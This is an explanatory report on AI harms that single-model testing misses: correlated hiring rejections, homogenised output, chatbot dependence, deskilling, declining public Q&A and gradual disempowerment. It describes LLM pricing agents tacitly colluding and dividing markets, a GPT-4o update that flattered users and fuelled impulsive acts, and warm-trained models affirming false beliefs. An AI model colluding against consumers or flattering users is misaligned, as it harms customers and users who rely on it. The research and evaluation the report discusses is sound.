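This evidence comes from a real market, although the tools were not language models. It doesn't establish that the rejections were mistaken, since someone may be a poor match for all ten jobs. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if each company had decided independently. But the researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed one ordinary reason for repeated rejection. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the effect of sharing a vendor.

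Applying more widely reduces the risk of being rejected everywhere. When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But applicants usually look for particular kinds of job. In a more realistic simulation, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

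Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the overlap may come from the questions.

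Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers considered the same applicants for the same job. Each employer ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If all 20 employers had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have gotten no interview.

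*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open-weight models from different developers by having them choose between pairs of fictional applicants in 76 occupations. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine models chose that person less than half the time. After post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, the share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

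| Study | Form of agreement | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Ten positions all reject an applicant | About 0.02%, at the average rejection rate of 41.8% | 4% |
| Kim and colleagues, test questions | Two models that are both wrong give the same answer | 33% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, simulated market | None of 20 employers interviews an applicant | 0.3% | About 20% |
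| Bone and colleagues | At least nine of ten post-trained models prefer the other applicant | About 1% | 17.3% |

Most of the increase that Bone and colleagues found came from closer agreement about qualifications, so many of the rejections may have been reasonable. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants, and afterwards the models excluded about 20% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. A developer could find the age bias by testing its own model, but not how many people would be rejected almost everywhere. The ten models were much smaller than frontier models and saw only short profiles, so the exact percentages may not apply to real hiring.

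Buying from several developers may protect customers less than they expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that different systems already in use tended to succeed or fail on the same cases, and that improving the models mostly did not change this.

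Combining results from many employers can also hide a harm. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended each racial group at rates similar enough to avoid scrutiny under US employment guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, about 11% had a statistically significant gap that put Black applicants below the guidelines' threshold. Evaluators therefore need results for each position as well as for the whole market.

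### How a more accurate tool can make decisions worse

A shared tool can make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still not be worthwhile. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this with a mathematical model in which two companies, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each company can rely on its own recruiters or on a more accurate ranking tool available to both.

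A simplified example shows how the shared tool can do harm. There are three candidates, two good and one bad. Each company's recruiters rank the bad candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The shared tool ranks the bad candidate first 10% of the time, second 45% and last 45%. Neither method can tell the two good candidates apart. The table gives a company's chance of hiring a good candidate.

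| | The other company uses its recruiters | The other company uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| This company uses its recruiters | 74% | 72% |
| This company uses the tool | 82% | 72.5% |

Each company does better with the tool whether or not the other uses it, so both adopt it. Each then has a 72.5% chance of hiring a good candidate, down from 74% when both used recruiters. The tool raises the chance for the company that picks first from 80% to 90%. But the company that picks second must now take the second name on the same list, instead of getting a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates, so its chance falls from 68% to 55%.

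A test would correctly show that the tool ranks candidates more accurately than recruiters do. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, for a broad class of ranking errors, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate tool that has this harmful effect. But a tool that is accurate enough will still improve hiring overall.

The loss also has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the model to any number of companies and sources of advice. They proved that when every company chooses the source best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half what the best combination of choices would achieve. The proof assumes that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a source has a strong systematic bias, the loss can be much larger.

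In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that if the ten employers have ten vacancies between them, they will hire ten people whether or not they share a model. (Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) A shared model changes who is left without a job, but it leaves more people without one only if employers fill fewer vacancies. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct in one shared ranking than in many different ones.

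This is a strong objection to the claim that shared hiring tools increase unemployment, but it is weaker where there is no fixed number of places. If two doctors rely on the same model, a second opinion may repeat a missed diagnosis, and no other patient benefits from the mistake. Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared ranking could leave the same people unemployed each time they look for work, while varied rankings would spread the rejections more widely.

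### Similar output

AI can improve each piece of work while making the whole collection less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with one story idea from GPT-4, or with up to five. Other people then judged the stories without knowing how the writers had worked.

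Stories written with up to five AI ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included suitability for publication. But stories written with AI ideas were also about a tenth more similar to one another than those written without. Scoring each story separately would have shown only the improvement, because measuring similarity requires comparing stories.

The loss of variety can matter even when every user is satisfied. If the owners of 50 restaurants each ask a model for a name and all get the same appealing one, each owner might give it the highest rating. But the name would not distinguish any of the restaurants.

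Switching between models may not restore the variety. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that different language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that the code a model wrote was less varied than the code it had learned from. Changing the prompts or making the model's word choice more random did not solve the problem.

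AI assistance doesn't always make people's work more alike. The effect depends on how they use the AI's ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 participants ideas from ChatGPT and from earlier participants before asking for their own. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection than groups that saw none, but their individual ideas were no more creative. Doshi and Hauser found nearly the opposite.

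A developer could detect part of this harm before release by giving a model the same request a thousand times and comparing the answers. This would measure how varied the answers are, but not how much people would edit them or how many people would make the same request. These experiments used short tasks, so they can't establish whether published novels or advertisements have become more alike. Competition may limit the effect. Kim and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Raghavan in which companies can gain by choosing a less accurate AI model that differs from their rivals'.

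### Agents that affect each other's decisions

When companies let AI agents make decisions, each agent's choices change the conditions the others face. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated two competing companies, each with its own language model agent setting prices. After every round, each agent saw both companies' prices and how much its own company had sold. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-term profit but did not suggest that they cooperate or avoid price wars. The agents could not exchange messages.

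The agents quickly arrived at prices well above the competitive level, the level at which neither company could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Suppose two shops charge $10 and each earns $400 a day. If one cuts its price to $9, it might earn $500 a day until the other does the same, and then both would earn $300. If the other shop matches the cut the next day, the first earns $100 more for one day and $100 less every day after that. Both shops can therefore profit from keeping the price at $10 without discussing it.

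The agents' behaviour fitted this pattern, as they tended to respond to a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several rounds. To test whether written concerns about price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues paused the simulation, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and then resumed the simulation. Prices rose substantially.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. One set of instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to a monopoly's. A regulator reading either version would find no request to collude. In a later version of the study, GPT-5.2 produced similar results, which suggests the problem was not confined to older models.

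A test of one agent would probably have missed this behaviour. If testers held the rival's prices fixed, they could measure how well the agent earned a profit, but not how two agents would react to each other. If they asked the model to help arrange a price-fixing agreement, it might refuse and so pass the test, but the agents in the experiment never needed an agreement. Testers could detect the behaviour before release by putting several agents in a simulated market.

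Evidence from real markets is less direct. Assad and colleagues (2024), cited by Fish and colleagues, studied German petrol stations. They inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. Adams and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between prices and costs grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing, though better demand forecasts could explain some of that growth.

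Neither finding establishes that language models outside the laboratory raise prices by avoiding competition. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools only recently. Real companies also have more rivals than the two in the main experiment, and managers can override an agent's price.

Competing agents can raise profits in other ways. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models ran companies that sold several products. Although the models could not communicate directly, they divided the products between them, so each company faced less competition. The paper also describes a study in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents, at customers' expense.

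Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market where some AI agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. The leading models made good purchases when they could easily find suitable sellers, but their results worsened as the number of options grew. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Testing a buying agent with a single offer would not reveal this bias. The bias could lead real businesses to invest in faster replies instead of better products, but the simulation did not show that this happens.

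*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The pricing agents are an example of collusion. Miscoordination can occur even when agents have the same goal, for instance if thousands of navigation agents send drivers down the same empty side street and block it. In a conflict, agents with different goals leave everyone worse off, such as when two keep raising their bids for something neither client needs. An agent that cooperates readily may avoid conflict but be more likely to collude, so testers can't assume that a good result for one type of failure applies to the others.

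### Products built by several companies

Interactions between components can also cause harm inside a single product. One company may supply the model, another may host it, and a third may add instructions, filters and a database. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls the combined effect of such components a "cascade".

One example is an employer's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The chatbot's database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's classifier then classifies the combined text as a crisis. The language model receives a crisis plan and writes a reply that fits it. The employer receives a formal report about an employee who may only have had a stressful day.

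The model's developer could test the model's response to a crisis and find nothing wrong. The classifier's supplier could report high accuracy on messages that people had labelled as crises or ordinary complaints. The mistake arises because the classifier receives messages that the employee did not choose to include, and the model treats the resulting classification as fact. A test of the complete chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report, but the testers would need access to each component to find out why it was filed.

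This example is hypothetical, and Neumann and Singh do not measure how often such failures occur in real products. But they do identify a practical limit on what a model developer can test. If customers can choose among 5 models, 10 sets of instructions, 8 filters and 6 databases, they can build 2,400 different products. The developer can't test them all, and it may not know that most of them exist.

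The company that assembles a product can test for these failures more easily, because it has to test only its own combination of components. Many of these failures are therefore out-of-scope harms that a short test of the finished product could find. But the company may not see how its suppliers' components work or know when they change. Testing is even harder if an AI agent chooses its own tools during a task, because the agent may use a combination that did not exist when the company tested the product.

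## What effects build up in users over months?

Some harms develop over many conversations with the same person, whereas a chatbot that files an unnecessary report about an employee does harm in a single conversation. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may come to depend on it, lose a skill they no longer practise, or grow more certain of a false belief. Each answer may look acceptable because the harm is a change in the person.

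Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety evaluation to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Testers can answer that from a transcript, but they can't learn from it whether the user is lonelier than six months ago. Even when people take part in safety tests, they usually judge the answers as outsiders, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). That paper is mainly about people who use AI to harm others, but the same gap affects tests for harm to users.

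A hypothetical case shows how acceptable answers can add up. A user thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague is plotting against them. A chatbot's slightly too agreeable reply raises the odds by a fifth, which makes the user 64% sure. A grader might find little wrong with that reply. But after ten such conversations, a user who treats each reply as fresh evidence is 90% sure. The ten replies together contain no more evidence than the first, because all the chatbot's information about the colleague comes from the user.

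### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, measured changes in people directly. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, they asked 981 people, with an average age of about 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss any topic, a set personal topic or a set non-personal topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

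On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Both coefficients were −0.02, on a scale of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 0 to 5 for socialising. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, and reported more problematic use. The link was strongest for dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study was not an experiment. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting level, but that doesn't rule out other explanations. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to the chatbot more.

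The comparison between text and voice is more reliable, because people were assigned to them at random. People with the expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Among people who spent the same amount of time, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. This advantage disappeared with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. Comparing people with equal usage loses some of the benefit of random assignment, though, because the voice itself led people to talk for longer.

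Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than conversations in which they could discuss anything. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. A developer that looked for dependence only in personal conversations could therefore miss some of it.

Fang and colleagues also used automated classifiers to grade the chatbot's messages. The classifiers rated 47% of messages from the text version as empathetic, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral voice. The text version reminded users of the value of human relationships most often and rarely ignored their boundaries. It would probably have ranked best if judged by its answers, yet at equal usage its users were a little lonelier and more dependent than voice users. This analysis was exploratory and the differences between users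 were small. Still, it suggests that grading answers can rank products differently than measuring users' loneliness and dependence.

The trial provides little evidence about heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole month, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could not detect changes during that week. A developer could run a similar trial before release and add a group that doesn't use a chatbot. That trial should be designed to detect benefits as well as harms, because Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term and may have helped prevent suicides.

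### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

People can also lose a skill when AI does part of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who began using AI to find growths in the bowel. In the three months before they began, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger.

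The study was observational, so the decline may have had causes other than AI use. The doctors examined different patients in the two periods, and some of the later patients may have had fewer growths. A heavier workload could also have made the doctors less thorough. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Three months of results also don't show whether the decline would have continued or reversed. The AI analysed images during a physical procedure, so the result may not apply to people who write or program with a chatbot.

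A hospital could test for this effect in a trial by having doctors work without the tool on some days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period, and more if results varied a lot between doctors. Such a trial is feasible before a tool goes on general sale, but it would have to last long enough for the skill to fade. Testing only the AI's accuracy would not reveal the effect. A more accurate tool might cause a larger loss of skill by giving doctors less reason to search for themselves.

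### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update got through the company's tests.

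The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran the model through automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results, including those on behaviour, were generally good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. Finally, it gave the model to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it, and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing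 version.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, warned that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

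OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. But none of this work had produced a test that a new version had to pass before release, so sycophancy in GPT-4o was an out-of-scope harm. A short test could probably have caught it. For example, testers could have described bad plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each endorsed them.

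A longer trial with real users might still have missed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update if OpenAI had kept measuring whether people liked the answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use changes over time. OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could learn how months of use would affect people.

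OpenAI noticed the problem within days because the change was abrupt. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since launch. If each update had made the model only slightly more flattering, comparing each version with the previous one might not have raised concern.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when user ratings were good and the evidence was hard to quantify. It also planned to have volunteers try some new versions first and comment on them, give more weight to its experts' impressions, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

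### Signs of attachment and psychosis among users

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress or unusual attachment. The table's last column converts the percentages into numbers of people.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | People per 100 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
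| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. Such rare signs are hard to count. Suppose 1,000 of every million users show one of them, and a classifier detects 90% of those users but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 others. It would flag 900 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the estimate would be nearly twice the true number. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss more people in distress.

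The figures also have no comparison group, so they don't establish that ChatGPT caused any of these problems. Some people have psychosis or mania whether or not they use a chatbot.

A weekly percentage could describe very different situations over a year. If the same people are strongly attached every week, they make up 0.15% of users and may need sustained help. If different people show signs each week and the set of users stays the same, almost 8% would do so at some point in the year, but their attachment would be brief and may end without harm. OpenAI would have to follow individual users over time to tell these apart.

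A trial the size of the OpenAI and MIT study could not measure effects this rare. At a rate of 0.15%, one or two of its 981 participants would show heightened attachment in a given week. A trial would need about 16,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.30%. A questionnaire can detect smaller shifts in average dependence with far fewer people, but the average can barely change while a few people become severely attached.

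With the same announcement, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests before release. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated grader judged that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. On similar conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Across all the mental-health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, so there is no agreed standard for judging some answers.

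These are large improvements in how the model responds to someone who already seems attached. They don't show that fewer people become attached, because a user may grow reliant on a chatbot through hundreds of helpful conversations with no sign of a problem.

A few weeks later, OpenAI made ChatGPT sound warmer and more conversational. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) gives some reason for concern. It found that models trained to sound warm made more errors and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the users sounded sad. Standard benchmarks contain few sad users, which may be one reason the warm models' scores held up. Testers could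 catch this problem before release by adding expressions of emotion and mistaken beliefs to existing questions. The study did not test OpenAI's November update, so it doesn't show that the update made ChatGPT less accurate.

### Tests that follow a conversation

Developers have begun to test longer conversations, in which what the user said earlier can change the meaning of a request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also considers signs of danger spread over several conversations. A model now writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them later. In OpenAI's tests of such cases, its measure of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for acute dangers, so they would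 not help detect a user's slow withdrawal from friends.

Anthropic's November paper recommends having one AI model play the user and react to the tested model's answers. Unlike a fixed script, this lets the conversation develop differently each time. Business Standard describes an example in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as a search for a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Many of the questions would seem harmless on their own. Anthropic fails the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's explanation that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

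Grading whole conversations instead of single answers can change a result considerably. If a model gives a bad answer 2% of the time and its bad answers are independent, it will give at least one in 33% of conversations with 20 answers. A tester who reported only the 2% would make the model look much safer than it is for someone who has long conversations.

The paper also warns against counting refusals as a measure of safety. A model that refused every question about suicide could score well while leaving a person in crisis without support. Anthropic therefore wants testers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

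Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme, suggests at least 100 distinct cases for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. The smaller number is understandable because experts have to design and check each case, but a test of that size can easily miss rare failures. By the rule of three, 100 independent conversations without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

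The guidance also describes simulated users as imperfect and recommends checking them against real use where possible. Slow harms are hard to study even with realistic simulated users, because they have no friends to neglect and no skills to lose. Testers can instruct a simulated user to act as if it depends on the chatbot and then grade the answers, but this assumes the change that a study of dependence would have to measure. Even a long test conversation is short compared with months of real use, since someone who sends ten messages a day sends about 1,800 in six months.

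### Children and older people

Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers mostly test general-purpose AI as if its user were a typical adult. In 2021, for instance, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult would probably have recognised the danger. A short test that included a child asking for a challenge could have caught this failure.

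The same answer can also do more harm at some ages than at others. Williams and Scurrell name five things that affect the risk: how well people understand what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning or trying to maintain the skill they hand over to it, how much money or authority they can commit on its advice, and how likely it is to replace human contact. They judge that four of the five raise the risk for people over 65, more than for any other age group. An older person may control a lifetime's savings but find it harder to judge a chatbot's financial advice.

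Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion. About a fifth of those users spent at least as much time with AI as with friends. The survey doesn't establish whether the companions displaced friendships or whether teenagers with fewer friends were more likely to seek out AI companions.

Some evidence suggests that age matters, but it is uneven. Williams and Scurrell rely on published incidents and lawsuits, some of which contain unproven allegations. They acknowledge that such records overrepresent severe cases and cases from large organisations in rich Western countries, and that their five factors still need validation. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, older participants tended to be more dependent on the chatbot at the end, but this finding was exploratory and most participants were middle-aged.

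Williams and Scurrell also suspect that relying on AI for a skill does more damage while a person is still learning it. They present this as a hypothesis because the supporting research comes from adults. Testing it would require a different design from the study of Polish doctors, because a pupil who has always written essays with a chatbot has no earlier unaided writing to compare against. Researchers would have to follow such pupils for months or years, alongside a similar group who learned without a chatbot.

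Williams and Scurrell propose that outside evaluators continuously test systems already in use with simulated users of different ages. Panels that include child psychologists and specialists in ageing would then investigate the problems these tests reveal. A developer could also use both methods before release to find unsafe instructions or answers that a child would misunderstand. For dependence and lost skills, Williams and Scurrell recommend monitoring real use, with separate results for each age group. Those results would need careful interpretation, because a 75-year-old may trust a chatbot more than a 25-year-old either because of age or because they grew up without computers. If the reason is growing up without computers, the difference might disappear in the next generation.

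## Which slow effects become hard to undo before they are measured?

Researchers who follow users or workers for several years may find a harm that no test before release could reveal. Their finding is most useful if someone can still reverse the harm without too much difficulty. The sociologist David Collingridge described the problem of acting in time in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its social effects to justify changing it. By the time they know the effects, control has become "costly and slow", as Collingridge writes in a passage that *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes.

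Slow effects become harder to undo as people and institutions adjust to the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology form and obstruct later controls. For example, a law firm that has hired no trainees for five years has few young lawyers to promote and may have invested heavily in the software that replaced the trainees. It could start hiring trainees again, but the change becomes harder each year. Many slow harms can likewise still be reversed, so they would not count as "irremediable" under OpenAI's framework.

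### Comparing two times

A finding comes too late if researchers need longer to detect an effect than the effect takes to become hard to undo. Suppose employers give AI the work on which trainees used to learn, and youth unemployment rises by half a percentage point a year as a result. If a national survey can only detect a rise of at least two points, researchers will find the effect after four years. If employers close their training schemes after three, the finding comes a year too late. The government would then have to pay for new schemes and find people to teach in them, whereas before the closures it could have supported the existing ones.

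A larger survey could detect the effect sooner. To detect it after three years, when it is only 1.5 points, researchers would need about 1.8 times as many respondents. If governments take a year to respond, researchers would have to detect the effect after two years, when it is one point, and would need four times the original number of respondents.

Faster adoption makes an effect easier to detect but leaves less time to act on it. If employers adopted AI twice as fast, the larger survey would detect the effect after one year. The government would still take another year to respond, and employers would have closed their schemes six months before it did.

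In real cases, effects usually become harder to undo gradually, and nobody knows in advance when it will be too late. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first reported the employment gap among young US workers two years and nine months after ChatGPT's launch. That may or may not have been early enough to protect the ways young people learn these jobs. Detection can take far longer, as with chemicals whose effects appeared decades after people began to use them.

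### Public questions about programming

Chatbots have slowly reduced the knowledge that people share in public, an effect researchers have measured unusually well. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers post questions and volunteers answer them for anyone to read. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that posts there fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release.

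Stack Overflow had been shrinking since at least 2016, when it received about 110,000 posts a week, so ChatGPT can't explain the whole decline. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT is officially unavailable. The other two covered mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then handled poorly. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The researchers consider this a minimum, because ChatGPT probably took some posts from the comparison sites too.

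*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the decline continued. By November 2025, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the level predicted from the trend before ChatGPT. This estimate doesn't use comparison sites, so it may include the effects of other changes since 2022. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) treats AI as having sped up the decline of such sites, not as its only cause. Yahoo Answers, for instance, closed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

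The remaining questions are harder. In a sample of Python questions, Han and colleagues found that the share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. If the 80% fall in questions also applies to Python, the number of advanced questions still fell. For every 100 questions that the old trend would have produced, people now ask 20. About 11 of those are advanced, compared with 15 before, and only one or two are basic, compared with 33.

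The researchers checked an AI model against human ratings, then used it to sort these questions by difficulty. A second measure, the complexity of the code in people's questions, rose only about 5% relative to its earlier trend, so the percentages may overstate the shift towards harder questions.

Programmers probably now get much of the help they used to find on Stack Overflow from private conversations with chatbots. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study by Burtch and colleagues in which ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site, which suggests that people were not simply abandoning online discussion.

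Programmers who now ask a chatbot instead of posting on a public forum no longer leave a public copy of the answer. If 100 programmers have the same problem and one asks about it on Stack Overflow, the other 99 can read the reply, and anyone who spots a mistake can correct it for all of them. If each asks a chatbot instead, all 100 may get help sooner, but nobody else can see or correct the answers. The records of those conversations belong to the company that runs the chatbot, so its competitors can't train their models on them as they could on public posts. This could strengthen the leading developers.

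Beginners may also lose a way into the field. Han and colleagues suggest that easy questions provided one, though they did not measure whether anyone now learns less. Studies disagree about who has stopped posting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell by similar amounts among novices and experts in the first six months, whereas *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research in which the decline came mainly from newer users.

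Counting the missing questions may overstate the loss, because some of them already have answers online. The fall in questions was largest for the most widely used languages, which already had the most answers. The loss could matter more for a programming tool that comes out next year, which has no archive of answers to beginners' questions. Programmers may also be sharing knowledge elsewhere. *Coding Alone?* found that programmers' output on GitHub became less closely tied to their participation in public discussion on the site, but left open whether the exchange had moved to other channels.

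Researchers could detect this effect within six months because every post is public and dated. But the decline continued, and by December 2024, three months after del Rio-Chanona and colleagues published their study, the monthly number of new questions was 76% below its November 2022 level. Nobody has established whether the volunteers would return if people started asking questions in public again. A test before release could have measured how well ChatGPT answered programming questions, but a high score would have seemed like a good result.

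### Institutions that need people less

Some researchers fear a much larger loss of the same gradual kind. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
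2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because none of these systems can work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence become weaker.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
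5. Problems in one system spread to others, as when companies use profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect important decisions, and might eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

People rarely notice the influence they have always had over their government. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It also depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government could neglect its citizens with fewer consequences for itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and therefore depend less on their people.

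They also warn that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could make the problem worse. People would then depend on the government for their living when it no longer needed their work.

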